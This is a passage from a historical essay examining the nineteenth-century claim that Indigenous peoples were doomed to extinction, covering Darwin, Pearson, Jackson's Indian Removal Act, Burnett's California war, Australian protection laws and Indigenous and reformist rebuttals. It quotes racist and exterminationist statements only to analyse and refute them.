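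McGregor finds the racial ladder in *The Descent of Man* itself, rather than blaming it on Darwin's followers, and gives two reasons why Darwin used it. Some of Darwin's opponents taught that humans had begun civilised and that savages had degenerated. Darwin reversed their story, which put civilisation at the end of a single line. He also had to connect humans with apes when there were no generally accepted fossils linking them. Older race science had already ranked peoples, and by reading that ranking as a sequence in time, he could use living races to fill part of the gap. He could not easily explain human differences by separate evolutionary paths, because he still had to prove that humans had evolved at all.

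Evolutionists explained the remaining gap between apes and humans by saying that the intermediate forms had died out, and it helped their case if such forms seemed to be dying out in the present. McGregor argues that predicted extinctions served as evidence for evolution, since nothing seemed to demonstrate progress better than supposedly superior organisms visibly replacing redundant ones. A scientist who doubted that Aboriginal people were doomed would have been giving up useful evidence.

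I find no conflict between this reading and Darwin's better instincts. Barta documents that Darwin once told himself never to write "higher or lower", only "more complicated", but Darwin constantly broke this rule in *The Descent of Man*.

### Confidence without data

Australian scientists had almost no population figures to support the "dying race" claim. Colonial censuses sometimes included an estimate of the Aboriginal population and sometimes left it out, and the definition of "Aboriginal" kept changing. McGregor gives the Queensland numbers as 70,000 in 1881, described in the census as "a very crude estimate", 20,000 in 1886 and 26,670 in 1901. Taken literally, these figures mean that the population fell by 50,000 in five years and then grew by a third. Otherwise, scientists relied on anecdotes about districts that had once been full of people, or about an old man who was the last of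 his tribe.

Anthropologists' accounts of the deaths were just as thin, and were inconsistent with the theory that Aboriginal people were losing a struggle with a superior white race. When anthropologists had to name a cause, they often blamed Asians. A. W. Howitt attributed much of the decline in Queensland to opium, and Frank Gillen told a South Australian parliamentary committee in 1899 that syphilis "alone" was responsible and that Malay traders had brought it.

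They did have measurements of bodies. T. H. Huxley had noticed a likeness between Aboriginal skulls and the fossil from Neanderthal, and many others followed him, taking measurements with callipers. Dr Alan Carroll reported that Aboriginal people had a grasping toe. W. Ramsay Smith declared in 1907 that Aboriginal people had "furnished the largest number of ape-like characters", and that further investigation made this truer. McGregor comments that Smith and his colleagues were looking for such features. Even Aboriginal people's skill at tracking, which plainly surpassed that of Europeans, was attributed to animal instinct.

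### Collecting from the "vanishing"

This research needed specimens, and the predicted extinctions made collecting urgent. Prichard had urged scholars in 1839 to record what they could before it was too late. By the end of the century, this work had become a large enterprise, which later writers named salvage anthropology. Howitt studied Aboriginal kinship and marriage because he thought they preserved an early step in the evolution of the family. Baldwin Spencer and Gillen recorded ceremonies that they regarded as forerunners of religion. Their notes remain valuable for reasons unrelated to the theory that societies evolve through stages.

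Collectors of objects and bones did more obvious harm. In the United States, many did not trust Native communities to keep their own traditions, so they took sacred objects to museums. Alanson Skinner, who collected for the American Museum of Natural History from 1910 to 1914, told Menomini owners that their objects would go to a "sacred place". His methods earned him the name "The Little Weasel". Other collectors emptied graves with little concern for whether relatives still tended them. In Tasmania, the Royal Society acquired Truganini's skeleton. By the late 1980s, estimates of the number of Native American bodies in museums and other collections ranged from 300,000 to 2.5 million.

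A ceremony is harder to continue once its objects are in a New York museum. Collectors who expected a culture to vanish therefore helped to remove parts of it, and the absence of those parts could then be mistaken for evidence that the collectors had been right.

### Pearson's defence of racial struggle

Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London and a leading advocate of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by selective breeding, said outright that the extinctions were good. He gave his lecture *National Life from the Standpoint of Science* in Newcastle in November 1900, soon after British defeats in the South African War. It came out as a book in 1901 and was reissued in 1905 and 1919.

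Pearson argued that children do not inherit the benefits of their parents' schooling, so a nation can turn "bad stock" into good only through selection. The one way he found in history for selection to produce a high civilisation was "the struggle of race with race". He therefore thought it harmful for white settlers to live beside an "inferior race", and said they should either stay away or "completely drive out" the inhabitants. Settlers in North America had driven them out, and he judged the result "a good far outbalancing its immediate evil". The only objection he saw was the sympathy readers had picked up from Cooper's novels and Longfellow's poems. He called the struggle "the fiery crucible out of which comes the finer metal" and believed mankind would stagnate if it ever stopped.

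Pearson said that nobody could escape these laws and that protest was useless. Yet he also complained that contact between white and black people too often suspended natural selection, and he wanted statesmen to prevent this. If settlers could suspend a law by hiring servants, then people could escape it. His African example also weakened his theory. He said that peoples in Africa had fought one another for thousands of years without producing a civilisation he thought worth comparing with Europe's, so struggle alone was evidently not enough to produce one. He suggested that the climate might be to blame.

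McGregor treats Pearson as the extreme case and notes that not every scientist would go so far. But he says scientists did agree that a race without conflict stagnates and that eliminating the "unfit" improves the species.

### The dispute over Darwin

Barta's 2005 essay argues that Darwin made colonial genocide look natural. Darwin had seen frontier violence on the *Beagle* voyage, and Barta credits him with unusual insight into the economic and political relations that destroyed Indigenous peoples. But Barta says Darwin then "confused matters" by fitting colonialism into an evolutionary history modelled on nature. Barta argues that the result fed ideologies of conquest that were far from Darwin's own "humane ethics".

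In *Darwin's Sacred Cause* (2009), Desmond and Moore argue that a passionate hatred of slavery drove Darwin's work on human origins. Apologists for slavery were claiming that black and white people had begun as separate species, and Darwin set out to show that they shared a common ancestry. The political theorist Larry Arnhart cited the book in his blog post *Did Darwin Naturalize Genocide?* (2009) to support his view that Darwin's science undermined scientific racism.

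In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that all races descend from "a single primitive stock". He cited the near-identical arrowheads made by distant peoples as a sign that they had similar powers of invention. Living with Fuegians on the *Beagle*, he had been struck by "how similar their minds were to ours". These passages contradict the charge, which National Geographic's *Book Review* of Desmond and Moore attributes to some creationists, that he justified slavery by denying that all humans are related.

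This does not refute Barta's charge, because a person can believe in one human family and still expect part of it to exterminate the rest. Lyell had believed both in 1832, and Darwin did in 1871. Barta's notes include an 1861 letter in which Darwin wished the North would proclaim a crusade against slavery, and wrote that "a million horrid deaths would be amply repaid in the cause of humanity". The letter clearly shows both his hatred of slavery and his readiness to weigh deaths against progress, although the progress in that case was the end of a crime.

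Darwin repeated, with near certainty, a prediction that Brantlinger traces through an enormous literature going back to the late 1700s, and he named the exterminators. He did not recommend the killing in either of his two passages, or suggest that anyone might prevent it. Barta is right that Darwin also presented extinction as natural, since he closed his section by calling the extinction of races "the same problem" as that of the fossil horse. The texts cannot show how many settlers or officials acted differently because of them. Not all of Darwin's readers drew Pearson's moral. Butcher (2023), in *Darwinism in Global International Thought, c.1859–1914*, describes a "Darwinian internationalism" that was influential across the world in the same decades.

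### Three errors in the reasoning

A writer had to make three separate mistakes to use natural selection to defend what happened in the colonies.

One mistake was to read "fittest" as "best". An organism is fit if it leaves more surviving offspring than its rivals in a particular place at a particular time. Wallace's example of weeds should have reminded him that the word is not praise, since nobody thinks a thistle is nobler than the plants it crowds out. As Darwin's fossil horse showed, horses died out in South America, yet Spanish horses later flourished in the same districts, so extinction did not even show that horses were unsuited to the country. And if "fittest" just means whoever survives, the word cannot be used to predict who will survive.

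Another was to read a description as a law. Indigenous populations were falling in several colonies, under conditions that included the loss of land, new diseases and war. A law would have to state which conditions cause such a fall and hold wherever they occur. Natural selection implies only that inherited differences which affect survival or breeding will become more or less common, not that a shrinking population must go on shrinking. Darwin's reasoning requires that a new check on population persist and that nothing offset it, and his own Hawaiian table shows how unsteady such a decline can be. The yearly rate of loss was 4.46 per cent in the 1830s, 0.81 per cent in the 1850s, and about 2.2 per cent after 1860. Extinction dates projected from these different periods would have varied widely.

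The last was to treat a law of nature as a justification. Even if the law had been real and every people on Wallace's list had been certain to die out, it would not follow that their deaths were good or that anyone had a right to hasten them. Every human being is certain to die, and no court accepts this as a defence to murder. To justify the deaths, a writer needs a further premise about what is worth having and whose losses count. Pearson supplied one when he weighed a "great nation" against the people it had driven out and gave those people almost no weight.

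## Speeches, laws and official reports that used the claim

In December 1830, seventy years before Pearson judged that the destruction of North America's peoples had done more good than harm, President Andrew Jackson made a similar argument to Congress. He admitted that it was melancholy to "tread on the graves of extinct nations", but said that nobody who considered the interests of the whole human race should regret it. Jackson argued this without a theory of natural selection, while he was carrying out the Indian Removal Act, which he had signed six months earlier.

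Officials who made the dying-race claim were usually working on a specific measure, such as a treaty, a militia or a budget. Their claims are easier to test than a scientist's because we can check what they had already decided when they spoke and what later happened to the people they described.

### Removal from the American South

About 75,000 Indians lived in the American South in 1830. The Choctaws and Chickasaws held roughly half of Mississippi, and the Cherokees held land in four states. Southern landowners wanted this land for cotton and slavery. *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act* (Jenkins and Gray, 2023) describes how a group of southern members of Congress met in the winter of 1826–27 to plan how to get it. They decided that the states should extend their own laws over the tribes, which would put Indians under the power of governments that wanted them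 gone. Georgia added the Cherokee lands to its counties in 1828. The next year it declared that Cherokee law would be void from June 1830, and Alabama and Mississippi soon did the same.

Jackson took the states' side. In his first annual message, in December 1829, he asked Congress to set aside land west of the Mississippi for the tribes and justified the request with the dying-race claim. According to the Miller Center's text, he said that the fate of the Mohegan, the Narragansett and the Delaware was "fast overtaking the Choctaw, the Cherokee, and the Creek". Unlike Barnard, he gave a cause, saying that white Americans had pushed the tribes from river to river "by persuasion and force" and had destroyed the resources they lived on. He also admitted that the government, while professing to civilise Indians, had "lost no opportunity to purchase their lands".

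Despite that confession, Jackson said it was "too late to inquire" whether the United States had been just in putting the tribes inside the boundaries of new states. He said their extinction did "not admit of a doubt" if they stayed there. He made the necessity claim conditional because he was asking for a law and needed an outcome that the law could change.

Two paragraphs later, Jackson dropped the condition. He said that Indians who stayed and obeyed state law would keep the farms they had improved, and would before long be "merged in the mass of our population". So he predicted that the same people, living in the same place, would die out and also that they would become ordinary Americans. Under both predictions, no tribe would still hold its land.

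Congress debated the bill the following spring. Senator John Forsyth of Georgia called the Indians "useless and burthensome" and said that white society needed their territory. In the House, his fellow Georgian Wilson Lumpkin argued instead that the growing white population would exterminate the southern tribes unless the government moved them. William Storrs of Connecticut, who led the opposition, agreed that the tribes were in danger and could not promise that they would survive where they were. But he thought the real purpose of the bill was to clear them out of the South, and he did not believe they would leave voluntarily. Lumpkin and Storrs made nearly the same forecast but took opposite sides on the bill. Jenkins and Gray find that a member's general ideology, as measured by his other votes, predicted his vote on removal better than party or region did.

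The Senate approved the bill by 28 votes to 19, after rejecting amendments that would have given the tribes more protection. In the House, petitions against removal had been arriving from all over the North, many of them organised by women, and some of Jackson's own supporters wavered. One of them, Joseph Hemphill of Pennsylvania, proposed sending three disinterested commissioners to ask the tribes whether they were willing to go, which would have meant a delay of up to a year. The Speaker, Andrew Stevenson, broke three ties in the bill's favour on procedural motions, and on 26 May 1830 the House passed it by 102 to 97. (Qureshi gives the majority as a single vote, which was in fact the margin by which the Senate later ratified the Cherokee treaty.)

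Historians disagree about how easily the Indian Removal Act could have been defeated. Claudio Saunt, whom Jenkins and Gray quote, imagines a coalition of opponents of government spending, supporters of the missionaries and opponents of slavery blocking the bill until the conflict between North and South overtook it. Jenkins and Gray reply that this would have required a series of improbable events. But they also think the Act would have failed without Jackson's persistent pressure and a friendly Speaker of the House. If they are right, its passage depended on political effort, which is evidence against the claim that removal followed from a law of nature.

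The Act authorised the president to exchange land with tribes that chose to move, and appropriated $500,000 for the purpose. Congress promised the new land to the tribes and their heirs forever in the third section, except that it would return to the United States "if the Indians become extinct, or abandon the same". Qureshi points out that Jackson was defending the Act as a way to save these peoples, while the Act included a provision in case they became extinct.

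#### The message of December 1830

Once the Act was in force, Jackson no longer had to persuade Congress that removal would prevent a calamity. In his second annual message, also published by the Miller Center, he argued that the disappearance of tribes was not a calamity. He said that true philanthropy accepts it as it accepts "the extinction of one generation to make room for another".

Jackson's comparison is soothing but does not work. When a generation dies, its own children inherit its property, and they have not usually forced their parents out. Jackson was asking his listeners to see themselves as heirs to people they were not related to, many of whom were still alive and wanted to keep their property.

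Jackson also said that an unknown people had built the ancient earthworks of the West and had been exterminated or had disappeared to make room for the "existing savage tribes". On this account, the Indians had once been newcomers themselves, and white Americans were only taking their turn. Archaeologists later in the century established that ancestors of the Indians had built the earthworks. Jackson said that the eastern tribes were "annihilated or have melted away", and that his policy continued the same change "by a milder process".

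Jackson said the government was buying out Indians who had become discontented at home "by events which it can not control". These events were mainly the laws of Georgia and its neighbours, and Jackson had told the tribes that he would not support them against those states. When the Cherokees took Georgia to the Supreme Court and won, he did not enforce the ruling.

The people Jackson's message called "few savage hunters" included the Cherokees, who had a written constitution and a newspaper, the *Cherokee Phoenix*. In February 1830, three months before the House voted on Indian removal, the *Phoenix* published census figures showing that the nation had grown by 36½ per cent between 1810 and 1824, counting emigrants. A Pennsylvania newspaper reprinted the figures in March, in an article transcribed in the Murray County Museum's *Cherokee Population, 1830*. Cherokee writers also answered the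 claim directly, and members of Congress could have read their replies.

#### What removal did

Jackson reported that the Choctaws and Chickasaws had accepted removal "with great unanimity". According to Jenkins and Gray, many Choctaw chiefs and ordinary members opposed it, and Jackson's negotiators got their treaty by paying bribes and promising private estates to more than fifty influential men. The Chickasaw agreement lapsed when the tribe's delegates could find no acceptable land in the West. The Chickasaws signed another two years later, after squatters and whiskey sellers had overrun their country.

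The Cherokees resisted removal longest. In December 1835 a federal commissioner met between 300 and 500 of them at New Echota in Georgia, none of whom was an elected official of the nation. Twenty of them signed a treaty giving up all the nation's land east of the Mississippi. The National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears?* reports that more than 15,000 Cherokees protested. The Senate ratified the treaty anyway, by 31 votes to 15.

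In May 1838 soldiers began taking Cherokee families from their houses at gunpoint, and looters followed the soldiers. The army held most of the nation in camps through a summer of drought and poor sanitation. The survivors then travelled about 800 miles through autumn rain and winter ice, and the last arrived in March 1839.

Nobody knows how many Cherokees died during the removal. Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who went with them, estimated more than 4,000, and Jenkins and Gray accept a figure of about 5,000, close to a fifth of the nation. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Trails of Tears, Plural* attributes around 2,000 of the deaths to measles, dysentery and fevers in the camps before the main journey began. Julia Coates, quoted in a study guide published by Perlego, thinks that 2,000 to 2,500 died and that another 1,000 to 1,500 cannot be accounted for. The Choctaws had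 lost about 2,500 of their 20,000 people a few years earlier, when the government failed to supply enough food, clothing or shelter.

Even on Coates's figures, the policy Lumpkin had recommended as the only way to save the tribes killed many of their people. About a thousand Cherokees in Tennessee and North Carolina escaped the soldiers and stayed in the East, where Jackson had said extinction was certain. Their descendants are the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians.

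### Burnett's war in California

In his annual message to the legislature on 7 January 1851, Peter Burnett, the first elected governor of California, said that a white man, "to whom time is money", cannot work all day and then sit up all night to guard his property. After a few robberies, Burnett said, "he becomes desperate, and resolves upon a war of extermination". Red Lake Nation News (2016) reprints the passage in which he then predicted that this war would continue "until the Indian race becomes extinct". He expected this result with "painful regret", but called it a destiny "beyond the power or wisdom of man to avert".

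Within a few lines, Burnett moved from a settler who decides to exterminate his neighbours to an outcome that he said no human being could prevent. It is hard to find a plainer case of presenting a human decision as natural, because he stated the human cause at the start. He did not explain why Indians took livestock and attacked settlers. George Crook, an army officer who served in northern California in 1853, said, in roughly these words, that they fought when settlers had pushed them beyond endurance. His statement opens the California State Military Museum's *War in the Redwoods*.

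Governor Burnett could have prevented much of the harm. He commanded the militia and, according to the website California's Capitol, had already called it out twice in 1850. That same year the legislature had passed an Act for the Government and Protection of Indians, which let white Californians force Indians to work for them. Burnett also set aside state money to arm local militias, according to the Episcopal Diocese of San Diego's *Perpetuating Slavery & Discrimination* (2025). He was also under pressure from settlers. California Indian History, an index of archival documents, lists a letter of 2 January 1851 that forwarded a petition from settlers in Mariposa County for help against Indian attacks.

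Burnett resigned two days after his message, but the state kept paying for expeditions against Indians. Within weeks the legislature authorised a loan of up to $500,000 for them, and in 1852 it approved bonds for another $600,000. Congress later repaid much of the cost. State forces and volunteers killed many Indians over the following decade, so the state and federal governments paid for the extermination that Burnett had said nobody could prevent.

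Californians at the time could see an alternative. On 3 January 1851, four days before the message, the *Daily Alta California* published its hope that the arrival of federal Indian agents would do a great deal of good. The agents then negotiated eighteen treaties with California tribes, promising them reserved land. Californian politicians objected, and in 1852 the United States Senate refused to ratify any of the treaties.

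Governor Gavin Newsom quoted Burnett's prediction in 2019, when he apologised for California's treatment of Native Americans. R. Gregory Nokes writes in *Gavin Newsom calls out California's racist first governor* that Burnett had been nearly forgotten until then.

### Provision for a short future

In New Zealand and Australia, the best-known official uses of the claim are kinder in tone. Isaac Featherston, a physician who headed the provincial government of Wellington, reportedly said in 1856 that the Māori were dying out and nothing could save them. He reportedly added that compassionate colonists had a duty to "smooth down their dying pillow", and that if they did so, they could not later be reproached. The quotation is known mainly from Walter Buller, a lawyer and naturalist who repeated it in 1884, so the wording may have been polished in retelling.

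Featherston spoke of the Māori as a doctor speaks of a patient who can be made comfortable but not cured. He offered comfort to the Māori and a good name to the colonists. His work as a land purchase commissioner in the 1860s helps explain his concern for the colonists' reputation. He negotiated the sale of a large tract of Māori land between the Rangitīkei and Manawatū rivers, although some of those with claims to it disputed the sale.

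Some settlers in New Zealand argued for killing Māori rather than waiting for them to die out. In Te Ara's *The dying Māori and Social Darwinism*, the historian James Belich quotes Arthur Atkinson, a settler and soldier who read *On the Origin of Species*. Nine months later, during the war of 1863, Atkinson wrote that he could lie in wait to shoot Māori without anger because it was "a sort of scientific duty". Darwin wrote almost nothing about human beings in that book, and the duty was Atkinson's own idea. In 1868 a Wellington newspaper argued that colonists must exterminate their Māori opponents "to render the colonisation of New Zealand possible", a reason based on the colony's needs rather than on nature. Belich says that such calls were rare and that most people who wrote about the dying Māori lamented their decline.

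In Australia, the colonial magistrate William Hull told a select committee of Victoria's Legislative Council in 1858 that Providence intended inferior races to pass away before superior ones, and that "since we have occupied the country, the aborigines must cease to occupy it". Strzelecki had drawn a more generous conclusion from the same forecast. He wanted the government to hand out rations and to make extinction "less painful" by admitting that Aboriginal people were a conquered nation and leaving their own institutions alone.

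Colonial governments later passed laws to protect Aboriginal people until their expected extinction. In 1860 Victoria created a board to look after Aboriginal people, and in 1869 it gave the board wide powers over where they lived and worked. Queensland passed a protection Act in 1897 that let officials move people to reserves and keep them there, and other parts of the country copied much of it. Australians called the whole policy "smoothing the dying pillow", an image borrowed from Featherston.

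Legislators in Victoria planned for the disappearance of a people in an Act of 1886, which obliged most people of mixed descent under thirty-four to leave the Aboriginal stations and support themselves. The legislators expected the "full-blood" population to die out and did not want anyone else to take its place on the stations. They were using the same narrow meaning of extinction that Barnard applied to Fanny Cochrane Smith's children three years later. The stations lost many of their able-bodied workers. At Coranderrk, a farming community near Melbourne, the government took back about half the land in 1893, when fewer people were left to use it.

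Some protection policies allowed for the possibility that Aboriginal people would survive. McGregor finds "a glimmer of hope" for their survival in the policies of the Northern Territory, where Baldwin Spencer served as Chief Protector in 1912. A reserve created to give some peace to a people expected to die out can also give them somewhere to live if they survive, provided that nobody takes the land back.

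In 1865 the US Congress began an inquiry into Indian affairs and sent a questionnaire to politicians, army officers, agents and missionaries. Qureshi reports that twenty of the twenty-seven who replied thought Indian numbers were falling, and only one thought they were rising. One respondent listed Providence, white encroachment, dishonest agents and a "want of proper judicious attention" as causes. Another, asked for a remedy, wrote that there was none. The committee's 1867 report recommended reservations as the only alternative to extermination.

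Twenty years later Congress began to break up the reservations. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided tribal land into small farms for individual Indians and opened the so-called surplus to settlers and railway companies. As Qureshi notes, the act made no provision for Indian populations to grow. A child born after the division could only inherit a share of a relative's land. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Indians had lost roughly 90 million acres.

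### Declared extinct in New England

In 1829, Jackson listed the Narragansett among peoples who had already met their fate. They were then living on a reservation in Rhode Island, and they were still there fifty years later when the state decided to abolish the tribe.

In *Firsting and Lasting* (2010), the historian Jean O'Brien examined how New Englanders learned not to see such people. She read more than six hundred local histories from Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island, most of them written between 1820 and 1880 by ministers, lawyers and other amateurs. These writers often recorded a town's first white child, first church and first mill, as though nothing of note had happened there before. In town after town they also recorded a "last Indian", usually an old man or woman said to have died alone, though Indian families often still lived nearby.

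O'Brien's explanation is that the local historians counted as Indian only people of unmixed ancestry who lived as the historians imagined Indians had lived in 1620. This excluded anyone who had an African American or English grandparent, worked in a mill or went to sea. New Englanders did not apply the same test to themselves. They now had railways and factories and no longer lived as the Puritans had, but they still considered themselves New Englanders.

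In 1880 a committee of Rhode Island's legislature held hearings on the Narragansett and found nobody whom it considered to be of pure Indian blood. On that basis it reported that nature had already made the tribe extinct, so an Act would only end the name. The state bought the remaining common land for $5,000 and divided the money among 324 people, who received a little over $15 each.

To make those payments, officials had to list the living members of a tribe they had just described as extinct. The Narragansett kept their church and went on meeting, and many of them soon regretted the sale. In 1975 they sued to recover their land under a 1790 law that barred anyone from buying land from Indian tribes without the consent of Congress. A 1978 settlement returned about 1,800 acres. The federal government recognised the tribe in 1983, and its members trace their descent from the people on the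 1880 list.

O'Brien's histories show that the committee's reasoning was common, though they do not prove that any legislator voted as he did because he had read about his town's last Indian. The vote also had a precedent in Massachusetts, which had ended the separate status of its tribes in 1869 in the name of equal citizenship.

### Excuse, belief or cause

Historians have variously interpreted the claim's role in these events as an excuse for actions already decided on, as a sincere belief, and as a cause of the neglect that helped make it come true.

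The dates are the best evidence that the claim was an excuse for these actions rather than their cause. Jackson had already signed the Removal Act when he compared extinct nations to a past generation, and Burnett had already called out the militia twice when he announced an unavoidable war. Jackson's message of 1829 did precede the Act, but it came three years after southern members of Congress had settled on their plan. Belich argues more broadly that Europeans always valued racial theory more for its usefulness than for its accuracy. He cites the geologist Ferdinand von Hochstetter, who in one chapter of 1863 combined three incompatible theories of race, praised Māori progress and predicted Māori extinction.

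Hochstetter may be better evidence for sincere belief in the claim than for its use as an excuse. He was a visiting scientist with no farm to defend, and people often hold contradictory beliefs sincerely. McGregor's objection that the theory was more than a sop for disturbed consciences is strongest for men of this kind. Barron Field expected Aboriginal people to die out and was disgusted by the suggestion that anyone might therefore kill them. Strzelecki used the forecast to demand food and an admission of conquest, neither of which colonists wanted to give. Men looking for an excuse would be unlikely to have chosen those conclusions. Storrs similarly granted much of Lumpkin's forecast, although it weakened his own argument against the bill.

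The reversion clause in the Removal Act shows that Congress had considered who would own the land if the Indians died out, and had decided that the United States would. It is less clear whether legislators expected extinction. Qureshi takes the clause as a sign that they did, and they may have, but a cautious lawyer also provides for unlikely events, and the same clause covers a tribe that moved away.

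To prove that the claim caused neglect, we would need evidence that an official predicted extinction, refused help for that reason, and then lost people whom the help would have saved. None of these documents shows all three. The $500,000 that Congress appropriated for removal came to less than $7 for each Indian in the South, and Jenkins and Gray blame poor planning and lack of money for many of the deaths. But governments also underfund things because they are stingy or in a hurry. The land laws are better evidence. The Dawes Act left no land for a larger Indian population, and Victoria's Act of 1886 removed young adults from the stations before the government reduced the stations' land. In both cases officials planned for a smaller population and left the survivors with less to live on.

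A prediction made after a policy was adopted cannot have led to it. Even if the prediction came first, a desire for land may have produced both. Georgia had been pressing for Cherokee land since 1802, when the federal government promised to obtain it, and would have kept pressing whatever anyone believed about extinction. Yet the House passed the Removal Act by only five votes, so three members could have defeated it by changing sides. If Lumpkin's argument gave three uneasy Jacksonians a reason to think they were saving the Cherokees, the claim decided the vote. Party discipline could also have kept them in line, and there is no record that would show which it was.

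An excuse for past violence can also help cause later violence if people keep using it. Burnett spoke too late to have caused the expeditions of 1850, but just before California's legislature borrowed half a million dollars for more of them. Jackson's message of December 1830 came after the Indian Removal Act, but more than seven years before soldiers came to force the Cherokees from their homes.

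## Testimony against the claim from Indigenous writers, doctors and reformers

In December 1829, Jackson told Congress that the fate of the Narragansett and the Delaware was overtaking the Cherokees. That same month, the Cherokee Nation petitioned Congress, which was about to settle what Jackson had presented as a forecast. The signers wrote that the northern tribes were "now nearly extinct" and asked, "Shall we, who are remnants, share the same fate?"

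Critics objected to the dying-race claim on three grounds. Some said that a people's numbers were steady or growing. Some accepted the decline but denied that it had to continue. Others blamed the decline on the settlers and governments whose acts were killing people or driving them out. Many critics combined these arguments, but blaming Europeans did not by itself refute the prediction. Prichard and Merivale named Europeans as the cause and still expected whole peoples to vanish.

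### The Cherokees and William Apess

In their memorial, the Cherokee signers conceded a great deal, attributing the decline of "the red man" to God's will and writing that pestilence had spared only a few of the old tribes. But they argued that the land was their property, because their ancestors had held it since time immemorial and left it to their children, who had never ceded or forfeited it. Georgia and the president were now treating them as tenants at will, whom a landlord may evict at any time. The signers asked why, if that was their status, the United States had always needed their consent before taking land. They also asked why, if they had lost their rights by siding with Britain in the Revolution, their first peace treaty with the Americans did not mention it. They described the threat to them as a Georgia law, due to take effect on 1 June 1830, rather than a law of nature.

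The Cherokee Phoenix reported that the memorial was a free translation from Cherokee, and that more than three thousand people had signed it, nearly all in Cherokee characters. The newspaper offered the signatures as a reply to Thomas McKenney, the head of the federal Indian office and a supporter of removal. The House received the text from the Cherokee leaders Lowrey and Ross and 3,085 others, and printed it as *Memorials of the Cherokee Indians*. It tabled the memorial on 15 February 1830 and a month later referred it to the members considering the removal bill. On 10 May it heard and tabled another memorial, from a Cherokee Nation delegation, and on 26 May it passed the bill.

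John Ross, the principal chief, was blunter when he led a delegation to Washington before the New Echota treaty of 1835. In a memorial reprinted in the Cherokee Council's *The Cherokee Memorials*, the delegates wrote that "cupidity has fastened its eye upon their lands", and they accused the president of joining "in the work of destruction". They said that federal agents were making people's lives wretched so that they would enrol to emigrate, and that for four years the government had not paid the annuities it owed the nation. The delegation had offered to give up a good part of the land in return for protection of the rest. According to the delegates, the answer was in substance that they must surrender all of it or "be left to their fate", which here meant an official's decision not to protect them.

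Cherokee writers sometimes predicted extermination themselves. In September 1832 the Cherokee Phoenix expected "utter extermination" for the Indians then fighting the United States in the Northwest. The editor based this on white Americans' "deep rooted hostility" and their ability to murder Indians with impunity, while a single killing in return would start a war. The forecast was as bleak as Lyell's, but the editor's reasons showed readers what would have to change for it to be wrong.

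William Apess attacked the religious version of the claim. He was a Methodist minister, a veteran of the War of 1812 and a member of the Pequot, a people whose name the English had tried to abolish in 1638. In January 1836 he delivered his *Eulogy on King Philip* in Boston, about the leader, also called Metacom, who had led a war against the New England colonists in 1675. Apess asked how the region's tribes had been destroyed, and listed the colonists' instruments as "rum and powder and ball", together with smallpox and other diseases. He believed that colonists had spread disease on purpose, though he offered no proof of it in the speech. He answered people who said that Indians could not live among the civilised by saying that nobody should expect people to survive in "a sink of diseases" that they "had never been used to".

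Apess described a "deep rooted popular opinion" that God had decreed from all eternity that white Christians should drive the Indians out and take their places. As an example, he read out an 1835 letter in which an Illinois minister rejoiced that "the savage has left the ground for civilized man". Apess considered this blasphemy because Christians were "laying their own wickedness to God", which is a religious form of naturalisation.

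Jackson had told Congress in 1830 that nations die out as generations do, to make room for others. Apess used the same comparison to point to a motive. He said that people who claimed the Lord killed Indians to make room were like those who wish their friends dead "that they might get their property". He pointed out that plague had once filled London with corpses and that cholera had just done the same to cities on both sides of the Atlantic, yet nobody supposed that God was clearing those cities for somebody else.

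He still called himself "as it were the last", standing on the graves of his race, as in the elegies that white New Englanders were writing. He knew he was not the last, since he had recently helped the Mashpee Wampanoag of Cape Cod in their struggle to govern themselves, and he may have used the phrase because the audience would recognise it. He assumed that Indians had a future when he demanded "one general law" for everyone and told white people who wondered what Indians wanted to answer, "They want what I want".

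### The Select Committee of 1837

In London, the critics had more power. The House of Commons set up a Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes in 1835 under Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the parliamentary campaign against slavery. It covered Australia, New Zealand, the Pacific islands, Canada, southern Africa and South America. Most of its witnesses were British missionaries, officers and officials, but it also heard Jan Tzatzoe, a Xhosa chief, and Andries Stoffles, a Khoekhoe man, both from the Cape.

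In 1837, the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes found that native peoples had a plain right to their own soil, that British settlers had ignored this right, and that contact with Europeans had usually brought drink, disease, violence and falling numbers. It treated all of this as misconduct that Parliament could correct. It first recommended that the executive, meaning the governors and the Colonial Office, be responsible for protecting native peoples, because settlers were parties to the dispute and their legislatures could not be impartial. The committee also wanted to stop the sale of spirits, restrict land purchases, support missions and appoint official protectors in Australia. It advised against frequent treaties because it thought the two sides were too unequal to bargain fairly. The new Aborigines' Protection Society reprinted the findings with its own comments in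 *Report of the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes (British Settlements)* and campaigned for them.

The results were modest. While the committee was still sitting, the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, ordered the governor of the Cape to give back land he had just annexed from the Xhosa, but Britain annexed it again in 1847. In 1838 the government created a protectorate for the district around Melbourne, with a chief protector and four assistants, but abolished it in 1849. In the 1850s Britain granted self-government to most of its Australian colonies, and control of Aboriginal policy passed to the settlers' legislatures, which the committee had wanted to exclude from it.

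The committee had identified who caused the decline and denied that it was inevitable. But its main remedy gave Aboriginal people a guardian but no vote, and without treaties they had no agreement they could enforce if the guardian failed them.

### Nightingale's statistics

In *Sanitary Statistics of Native Colonial Schools and Hospitals* (1863), Florence Nightingale used statistics to try to find out why Indigenous people were dying. The idea came from a conversation with George Grey, the governor who rejected the doomed race theory, about whether European schooling harmed the health of children whose families had never had it. She drew up a form, and the Duke of Newcastle, then colonial secretary, had it sent to the colonial governors. It asked each school for its pupils' ages and sexes, the number and causes of deaths, and how many children left because of illness. She received returns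 from 143 schools, which had an average attendance of 9,938 children in total and reported 583 deaths.

| Colony | Yearly deaths per 1,000 boys | Yearly deaths per 1,000 girls | Deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natal | just over 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Canada | 12½ (both sexes) | 12½ (both sexes) | 27 |
| Ceylon | 14½ | about 3 | 341 |
| Sierra Leone | 20 | 35 | 190 |
| Western Australia | nearly 35 | 13 | 9 |

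In England the yearly death rate was 9.2 per 1,000 between the ages of five and ten, and 5.3 between ten and fifteen. Nightingale allowed for the pupils who went home to die and concluded that native children at school died at about twice the English rate.

Her figures are weaker than that summary suggests. The recorded death rate in Natal was no higher than in England, and the alarming rate in Western Australia rests on nine deaths in three schools, which had 66 pupils between them. The peoples she described as "decaying" lived in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and perhaps parts of South Africa, but 531 of the 583 deaths occurred in Ceylon and Sierra Leone, and no school in New Zealand sent a return.

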